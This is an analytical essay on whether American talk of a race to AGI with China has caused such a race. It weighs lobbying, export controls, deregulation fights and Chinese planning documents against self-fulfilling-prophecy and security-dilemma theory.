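# Do Racing Narratives Cause a US–China AI Race?

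## What does it mean to say that a narrative causes a race?

Many American officials, executives and analysts say that the United States and China are racing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most human mental work, and that the United States must get there first. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in New Digital Age, a trade site). Critics answer that the talk of a race was largely untrue when it began but may become true because people believe it and act on it. Werner (2024) makes the usual version of this argument in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, writing that American rhetoric about a Chinese threat "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

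The claim that racing narratives cause a US–China AI race could be wrong in more than one way. Beijing may have ignored the narratives, or they may have accurately described a race that was already under way. Checking the claim requires defining "AI race", because people use the term for several different things.

### What would count as a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary, and people often read the Chinese term more broadly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans, and note that a few people think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because AI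 systems would do part of the work of AI research and help produce better systems, which would then do more of it.

This expectation makes people think of a finish line. In most industries, a six-month lead is worth roughly six months of sales. If progress feeds on itself, the same lead might give its holder what philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" instead. Nobody knows whether AI could confer such a lead, but the causal claim requires only that governments believe it could. A government that thinks coming second means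 subjection has a reason to hurry, whether or not it is right.

Two or more actors are in a race when each speeds up its work because it wants to be ahead of the others. Two countries are not necessarily racing just because their AI improves in the same years. One critic, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), wrote that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that the AGI race in practice is between companies, most of them American. Those companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and would presumably continue to do so if China stopped developing AI. Their speed is therefore poor evidence of a race between nations. A better test is whether either country would slow down if the other did.

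A military arms race is different from a race to build AGI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military AI arms race and the corporate AI race separately, though in both, competitors feel they must build and deploy quickly to survive. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts many AI arms races, with a blurry line between civilian and military uses. China's army could buy thousands of autonomous drones to match American ones without anyone in Beijing wanting AGI. The two kinds of race overlap where leaders want AGI for the military power it might bring.

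The racing narrative is the public claim that the United States and China are in a race to AGI, that one of them will win, and that the winner must be the United States. Much of what gets called the racing narrative is milder. In the opening of the Action Plan, the White House wrote about having the largest AI "ecosystem" and setting global standards, and did not mention AGI. A reader in Beijing could see that as familiar industrial policy.

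In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual competitive race to develop AI. The dangers they named included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. The distinction is useful because either the narrative or the race can do harm without the other. A government that believes it is in a race may drop safety rules to win, even if nobody is racing against it, and two governments can race in secret without any public talk of a race.

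Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The two positions are compatible, because there can be broad competition in AI without a race to superintelligence. Others have also warned against this rhetoric. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) describes talk of an "AI arms race" as a mistaken view of the risks that adds new ones, and in June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays against viewing AI as a zero-sum competition.

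### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) explains it with a parable about a bank run in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay, and depositors come to withdraw their savings. The queue frightens other depositors, who join it. Within two days the bank is ruined, though it would have survived for years without the rumour.

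In Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in the bank story, a false belief about a situation leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour makes the belief true. Merton noted that whoever spread the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right from the beginning. If China did begin to race for AGI, Americans who had long said that it was racing could do the same. In Merton's example from international politics, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

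Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned the definition into a checkable sequence in which one party believes something about another, acts on the belief, and by acting makes it true. In the AI case, the sequence would be that American leaders believe China is racing to AGI, so they restrict its chip supply and push their own companies forward, and China begins to race as a result. Had they believed otherwise, China would not have raced. This counterfactual also avoids the old question of whether China was "really" racing at the start, which may have no clear answer, because it requires only that a different American belief would have produced a different Chinese policy.

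Biggs's conditions rule out some cases that seem to qualify. China must actually start racing. If American officials merely come to see every new Chinese model as a sign of a race, that is confirmation bias. The belief must also cause the behaviour, and Biggs doubts that one of Merton's own examples meets this condition. Merton argued that white Americans gave Black Americans poor schools because they thought Black Americans were less able, and then pointed to the results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, and asks whether changing the belief alone would have changed the behaviour. The same question applies to American chip policy. If the US government would have restricted chip sales to China for military reasons alone, even with no officials thinking about AGI, then critics are wrong to blame the racing narrative for the restrictions.

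Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening and think their belief was true from the start. American officials who had heard the warning and chose to race anyway might not fit his definition, but they could still cause a race.

Merton also described the opposite case in a footnote. He called it the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so that it fails. Some promoters of competition with China may be hoping for something like this. Werner thinks they expect a decisive American lead to bring China peacefully to the negotiating table, so that the alarm about a race would help to end it early.

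### The security dilemma

Unlike Merton's depositors, who are wrong about their bank, states can frighten each other into an arms build-up without being wrong about anything. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions, so they arm as well, and the first state ends up no safer.

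Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since the same model and data centre can serve a hospital or an army. Opinions differ on whether it favours attack. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. They also report James Fearon's reply that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

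The racing narrative affects this dilemma through beliefs about the stakes. Werner argues that if Chinese leaders accepted that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, it would be logical for them to try to catch up or, failing that, to stop everyone's progress. She names an attack on Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, as a possible result. American companies would then have persuaded China of the danger while trying to persuade Congress. But a security dilemma can also start without any narrative. Chip restrictions might alarm Beijing even if no American had ever spoken of AGI. In that case the policy would be the cause, and any racing talk would only accompany it. Whether such alarm is enough to start a race that neither side wants depends on what each expects to gain from restraint.

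### Six links

Put together, the claim that the racing narrative causes a US–China race to AGI needs the following to happen.

1. Americans spread the narrative. Speeches, official reports and lobbying records can show this.
2. The narrative changes American policy. Officials who use the words while doing what they would have done anyway do not count.
3. Beijing notices the words or the policy. Chinese officials and their advisers would cite American statements about AGI, or respond openly to American measures.
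4. Chinese leaders read what they notice as a threat. They might instead take it for salesmanship by American companies.
5. China speeds up work on AGI that it would not otherwise have done. This is the hardest part to establish, because it needs a judgement about what China would have done in a calmer world.
6. The United States reacts to the Chinese effort by going faster itself, and the loop closes.

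Beijing might react to American words that never became policy, which would bypass part of this chain. Otherwise, the claim fails if any step fails. Suppose someone thinks each of the first five steps is 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it have happened. The probability of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, but someone can find every step plausible and still think the whole claim is more likely false than true.

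Werner lists China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion fund for the Chinese chip industry, announced in May 2024, among China's responses to American chip controls. These are good evidence that Beijing noticed and disliked American policy, but weak evidence of a push for AGI, because a country that cannot rely on foreign chips has reason to make its own whatever it wants them for. Werner also dates the change in the American companies' message to about 2022, but the fund was the third round of such state investment in a decade, so China wanted its own chip industry before the narrative could have influenced it.

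### Rival explanations

Even if China did speed up after Americans began to talk of a race, the talk might not be the reason.

Perhaps Americans speak of a race because there already is one. In 2017, before most of the American talk of a race to AGI, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as CNAS noted. But leadership in AI might mean better factories and cameras rather than AGI. Stronger evidence would be Chinese plans or budgets for AGI itself that predate the American campaign, or a Chinese effort that kept its pace when Washington softened its tone. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add "at any rate in public", which matters because a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

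Alternatively, the promise of AI may produce both the talk of a race and the investment. AI improves, Americans grow excited or afraid and speak of a race, and China invests for the same reasons that Americans do. By 2019, according to CNAS, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. Most of them had no hope of beating the United States or China, which suggests that countries find AI worth pursuing even without a rival to fear. Werner herself traces the change in the companies' message partly to rapid progress in AI. If this explanation is right, Chinese spending should jump after technical breakthroughs, not after American speeches or new rules. This is hard to test because these events tend to come close together. The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on advanced chip sales to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month.

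The narrative may also serve mainly domestic purposes in the United States and have little effect on Beijing. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the publication Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects the narrative with a lobbying agenda that runs from military partnerships to lighter regulation. If this view is right, the rhetoric should rise and fall with bills and budgets in Congress, and Chinese policy should continue regardless. The link to Congress is easier to document than the lack of effect on China, but it is weaker evidence, because rhetoric aimed only at Congress may still reach Beijing. Transformer itself reports that the narrative is distorting debates about AI governance in China as well as in the United States.

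The most useful evidence would come from a period when American policy eased while the technology kept improving. The US has provided something close to this by repeatedly loosening its chip controls. Rendall and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the company may now ship to China under certain conditions. A Chinese push for AGI should weaken after such a step if American pressure was driving it, but continue if the technology's promise was. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because better chips also help Chinese companies go faster, whatever their government has concluded about American intentions.

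## Who says that the two countries are racing, and what has the claim changed in Washington?

Americans began to worry about losing an AI race to China in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Yi-Ling Lu, who recounts this history in *Transformer*, writes that technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation within a year. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

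Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, was apparently talking about AGI, unlike Booz Allen and Zuckerberg. According to a *New Yorker* report that Lu cites, he told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". If the project had existed, the United States would have had a real rival in a race to AGI from the start, and nobody could call the narrative a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in *The Wire China* that they still saw no sign of major Chinese investment in any such project.

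### How AGI entered the argument

People who called for a race with China seldom explained how anyone would win it. A writer for The Intercept (2019) attacked one appeal to repeat the national effort that followed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. The writer pointed out that this effort accompanied the building of nuclear missiles, and that victory over China in AI "remains completely undefined".

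In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". To compete, it asked for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. A government might want all of these policies even if it did not expect AGI soon or at all.

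Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022, people in Washington who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular. They feared that an authoritarian state might reach AGI first and use it to gain advantages, which they did not specify. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Lu reports, important members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. The ideas then popular in policy circles were that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. In 2023, the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House already listed the "race" among the dominant assumptions behind AI policy, alongside the belief that better AI always needs more data.

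In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Altman had earlier used the same comparison to describe what China was doing. Critics objected that the Commission gave almost no evidence that China was racing to AGI, and that its pages on AI contained basic factual errors. Since the Commission exists to study China, its failure to produce such evidence is some evidence that China was not racing, although even the Commission might have missed a secret programme.

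The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president: "America Must Win the AI War." In July the White House published the AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in its title. The plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", in a passage that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). But the meaning of winning had changed again. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack consists of chips, models and the software around them. Lu reports that Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved.

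In September 2026, while playing down calls for an AI slowdown, Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Rendall and colleagues quote both remarks as signs that the racing narrative has taken hold. The slogan could refer to superintelligence, weapons or market share. Americans have certainly spread the claim that there is a race, but its best-known recent versions leave open whether the race is to AGI.

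### The case that the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the most widely cited case against the narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an unpublished paper from May 2025. He says the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", though he does not deny that the two countries compete. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces, he accepts that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. But he rejects the claim that China is already racing towards that point, because Chinese leaders and their advisers mostly discuss AI as a way to modernise the economy.

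Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats his earlier warning that race talk encourages corner-cutting, and he also sees a danger in disagreement about the stakes. Some officials will push for superintelligence because they expect it to give their country lasting dominance, while others will consider this a fantasy. He asks whether mutually assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred both sides in the Cold War, would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do. His comparison weakens the advice to stop talking about AGI, since silence would leave the disagreement in place.

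In April 2026 he and three co-authors, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper on how technology companies have used the narrative. Lu's article in Transformer draws heavily on it. The companies and groups that invoked China wanted very different things:

| Who invoked China | What they wanted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
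| Palantir and Scale AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI | Military contracts: up to $10 billion for Palantir, and a $249 million deal for Scale AI |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data | Cheaper inputs and a large customer |
| American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules for Meta |
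| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Freer chip sales | Chinese customers |

OpenAI's 2025 comments to the White House on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million for elections. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

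The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found that the same rhetoric is used to oppose competition law and data-privacy rules and to argue for state support for AI development. Its researchers write that a sporadic talking point has become an institutional position that government, military and industry bodies promote together. Elsewhere, they note that the American companies may win patronage from other governments that want a chance in the race.

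Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded some of the research behind the race strategy and some of the journalism against it. Lu discloses that the foundation is Transformer's main funder. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two think tanks that Lu names among the apparent influences on Biden's China strategy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million.

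### Interested speakers can be right

A company can profit from a claim and still believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei has also written that AI agents smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Anyone who expects that and fears the Chinese Communist Party has reason enough to want the United States to be first. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the narrative probably believe it, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat.

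It can be hard to tell sincere claims about the race from self-interested ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI, and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a motive to promote the race. It also suggests that he meant what he wrote about AI, because he would lose money if progress stalled. But it is poor evidence of his views on China, because it mainly invests in energy companies, chipmakers and data centres, which can profit from American AI spending whatever China does.

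Those who say the two countries are racing also have facts to cite. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the contest into five races. It treats the race to innovate as the race for AGI and describes the American lead in it as fragile, with the best Chinese models only months behind and China catching up through both its own research and the theft of intellectual property. It says that losing the five races could cost the United States its prosperity and military security. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real and that Washington's strategy reflects genuine concerns, but considers the racing narrative incomplete. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. This is good evidence that Chinese companies are close competitors, but weaker evidence about the intentions of the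 Chinese government, which may want strong AI companies for other reasons.

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying about China to past cases in which groups with inside information, and a narrow interest in competitive policies, exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison works best for claims about the technology, because OpenAI and Anthropic know more than most officials about how close AGI might be, and officials partly depend on their word. The companies have no such advantage in judging what the Politburo wants, and the government's own China specialists should be better guides to that.

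The causal question depends on whether American officials acted on the racing narrative and would have done something else without it. The companies' sincerity hardly matters, just as a cynical rumour could have ruined Merton's bank as easily as an honest one if the depositors believed it.

### Has race talk stopped regulation?

The 2024 campaign against California's Senate Bill 1047 is a useful test because opponents explicitly invoked competition with China. The bill was the first US proposal that would have required companies to test the safety of their powerful models before release. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had already called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". His firm funded a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

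The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main objection was that it chose which models to regulate by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. He was also concerned about innovation, and talk of China may have added to that concern, but his stated reasons did not depend on China. The campaign shows that opponents of regulation found the narrative useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the narrative decided the result.

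Race talk was just as prominent in the 2025 fight over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May. Lawfare quotes the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" from advertisements supporting the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many of those senators presumably wanted to beat China but did not think this required a ban on state laws. Despite this defeat, the White House discouraged state regulation in the Action Plan, two months after the House vote.

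Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that race talk has led governments to give up regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri finds this belief in Trump's description of AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership", and in Vice President JD Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also finds it in OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper's title refers to his claim that each country drops safeguards for fear of the other, which leaves both more exposed.

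Abiri argues that deregulation would not help a country that was in an AI race, and he gives three reasons. He does not spend time on whether the race is real.

- A lead does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules gets only a brief advantage in exchange.
- Rules need not slow companies down. Clear ones reduce legal uncertainty, and Abiri argues that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD.
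- Speed without safeguards reduces security. It gives adversaries better tools for information warfare, spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and may end with AGI that nobody can control.

The point about short leads will not persuade someone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion, because they would think that a lead of a few months at the right time could be decisive and that a narrowing gap makes haste more urgent. Abiri's evidence on innovation has a different weakness. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where one review concluded that effects on competitiveness are generally small. Carmakers had years to adapt to new standards, while AI companies release new models every few months. His security argument, that a country gains little from being first to build a system it cannot control, is the strongest of the three because it holds even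 if the race is real and the lead matters.

The racing narrative may not have caused the deregulation. Abiri himself notes that the pattern predates AI, citing work on how online platforms used claims of competitive necessity to resist regulation. If companies made the same argument before anyone feared Chinese AGI, they would probably have opposed AI rules without the racing narrative too, citing cost and innovation instead of China.

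An official's appeal to China after a decision is poor evidence of why the government made it. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can hardly have been the reason for a revocation on the day of its release, though Trump may still have had the broader race in mind.

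The evidence from military spending is similarly ambiguous. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after the National Security Commission and companies such as Palantir had cited China in pressing for more. The increase was well short of the five-fold rise the commission wanted, and the Pentagon might have asked for more because of ChatGPT alone.

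### One race, two policies on chips

The chip controls of October 2022 are the best candidate for a policy that the narrative changed. Lu, citing *WIRED*, traces the work behind them to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission, and Chhabra and Buchanan became White House advisers on technology. Triolo describes the controls as the defensive half of a strategy that also aimed to help American companies reach AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write more cautiously that the wish for a lead in AGI was reportedly part of the motive.

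The dates support their caution. The National Security Commission asked for controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, as part of a programme that did not depend on AGI. Lu says senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls. Fear of Chinese AGI may therefore explain the later measures better than the first ones. The most ambitious later measure was Biden's diffusion rule, which limited access to American AI technology for countries around the world. Axios reported that by January 2025 Biden's senior staff described every move as "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

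Ó hÉigeartaigh gives another reason for doubt in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He expects some officials to dismiss superintelligence as fantasy but still want to stay ahead in AI, which they regard as an important but normal technology. They will think that staying ahead justifies at least some of the same actions. If he is right, such officials could have supported the chip controls without believing in a race to AGI.

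The Trump administration kept the racing language and relaxed export controls. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which also wants the United States to win, continued to ask for tighter controls. Both sides accept that America must beat China, so that claim cannot settle their dispute.

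How a government defines winning seems to matter. If it thinks the winner will be whoever builds AGI first, it has reason not to sell advanced chips to China, because doing so would help a rival at the worst moment. A government that thinks winning means having the most customers would see refusing to sell as giving away business. US policy has roughly followed this pattern. Officials who thought AGI was close built up the export controls, and officials who doubted it began to dismantle them. This is some evidence that belief in a race to AGI, rather than general talk of competition, changed policy under Biden.

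Commercial pressure could have produced much the same reversal. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to American technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad. Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Meta, Microsoft and others. It is therefore hard to know whether officials relaxed the controls because they doubted that AGI was near, or because they wanted to sell chips and found those doubts convenient. Beijing kept hearing that America had to win, even as American chip policy changed.

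## Is China racing to build AGI?

If Beijing was already trying to beat the United States to AGI in 2017 or 2022, the racing narrative was accurate rather than self-fulfilling. But "China" can mean the Communist Party's leaders and the ministries under them, or companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and these do not all seem to want the same thing.

Most of the evidence about China's leaders comes from official documents and speeches. Much of the dispute over those documents is about one Chinese phrase.

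### What the Chinese term means

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". In the English term, "general" describes the intelligence, usually understood as human intelligence, while in the Chinese term it describes the AI, so the phrase can also mean AI with many uses. A word order that matches the English exists but is much less common. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2022), a report for the think tank CSET, examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that Chinese writers use the phrase for a search for more broadly capable AI, which might end up less capable than humans, about as capable, or more capable.

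In its loosest sense, "AGI" describes products already on sale. CCID (2025), a Chinese state research institute, used the term for an existing industry and illustrated that industry's growth with the world market for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Zilan Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that parodies the hype. She advises anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously to first define "AGI" and specify whom they mean by "China".

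Other Chinese users of the phrase mean something close to the American idea. The computer scientist Zhu Songchun returned from Los Angeles in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with backing from the city government and two national ministries. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards AGI", 2026) lists a national laboratory that the institute set up with Peking University in 2023. Some Chinese state money therefore goes to AGI in the demanding sense, but this does not show that the national leadership has made AGI a priority.

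### What the central government has written

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens with the aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. According to China Justice Observer's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), an English summary of the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and make a major breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, as steps towards world leadership by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set these targets.

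Hannas and colleagues think a first-mover advantage in AI implies a lead that keeps growing, because AI may one day produce better versions of itself. If the State Council meant this by the term, it had something like the American idea of a race to AGI five years before ChatGPT. But "first-mover advantage" is an ordinary business term, and the government's spending did not suggest a belief in a runaway lead. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the government put only about $300 million into its AI "megaproject" and divided the money among dozens of small research projects.

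In August 2025 the State Council issued its AI+ plan, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). Its main targets are for uptake of "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. English-language accounts have overstated these targets. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes applications "across 90 percent of wide swaths of its economy", but the Chinese target is for how widely people use certain products, such as AI phones, cars, home appliances and software agents. Meeting it would not require AI to do 90 per cent of the work in any part of the economy.

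Most of the AI+ plan is about using AI in areas such as farming, manufacturing, health care, education and care for the elderly. In a smaller part on the technology itself, the State Council asks for new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. Beijing evidently wants stronger models as well as wider use of AI. However, the plan does not name human-level AI as the purpose of those models, and it does not contain the phrase 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") or mention the United States.

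The phrase "artificial general intelligence" did appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026. In the plan, China encourages work on AI that handles images and sound as well as text, on agents, on robots, and on groups of AI systems working together. It then says it will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as translated by the state news agency Xinhua in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to advance in parallel.

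Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI in 2017, but not in 2026, because the planners now treat general-purpose models as a separate item. Her argument is persuasive, and Xinhua's choice of English supports it. Beijing has now put AGI, in something like the usual sense, into its most important planning document.

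Beijing has not put much weight on AGI in its 15th Five-Year Plan. A commentator in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* complained that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, considers the plan's word "explore" a hedge, which suggests that Beijing is not convinced that making today's models bigger is the only way to more general AI. The plan is much more forceful about reducing dependence on foreign technology, calling for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" in computer chips, machine tools and several other fields.

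### Two readings of the same texts

The fullest argument that Beijing is seriously pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It argues that Chinese policy moved steadily towards AGI from the 2017 plan to the AI+ plan, and that Chinese leaders see adoption and advanced research as complementary. In their view, adoption brings growth and public support, while research gives the Party control over the core technology and a path to AGI.

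This is a good reply to those who treat every mention of factories or farm machinery as evidence against an interest in AGI. A government can want both industrial uses of AI and AGI, just as American companies sell office software while trying to build AGI. Jamestown's case that the national leadership does want AGI is weaker, because it often depends on a generous reading of the Chinese text.

One disputed text is the official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025. Jamestown quotes Xi Jinping as urging the leadership to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, and treats the speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But the Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, has no word for "decisive". It means roughly getting in early and gaining an advantage, and an official might say the same about another industry, such as electric cars. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*,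 draws the opposite conclusion from the same session, quoting state television's headline about an "application-oriented approach" and Xi's remarks on combining AI with industry.

The AI+ plan has led to a similar disagreement. Jamestown reads it as calling for companies with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese sentence uses only 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), without the word "general". Jamestown also counts a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but the ministry had spoken of 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which the Five-Year Plan later listed separately from AGI.

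Sources even disagree about when Chinese policy first used the term AGI. Trivium calls the 2026 plan the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Jamestown quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, in a phrase about mathematical models, but later in the same article says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. These claims are hard to reconcile unless 通用人工智能 meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI in 2017, which would weaken the claim that China has long been pursuing AGI.

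In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. They disagree about a Politburo meeting in spring 2023 at which China's top leaders first used the Chinese term for AGI. The believer thinks the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, since everyone was talking about it after ChatGPT. The sceptic cites an article published a couple of months later in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which explained the term by contrasting AI for special purposes with AI that can do several tasks. Party media often clarify policy in this way, so the article is better evidence of what the leaders meant than a guess about what they discussed.

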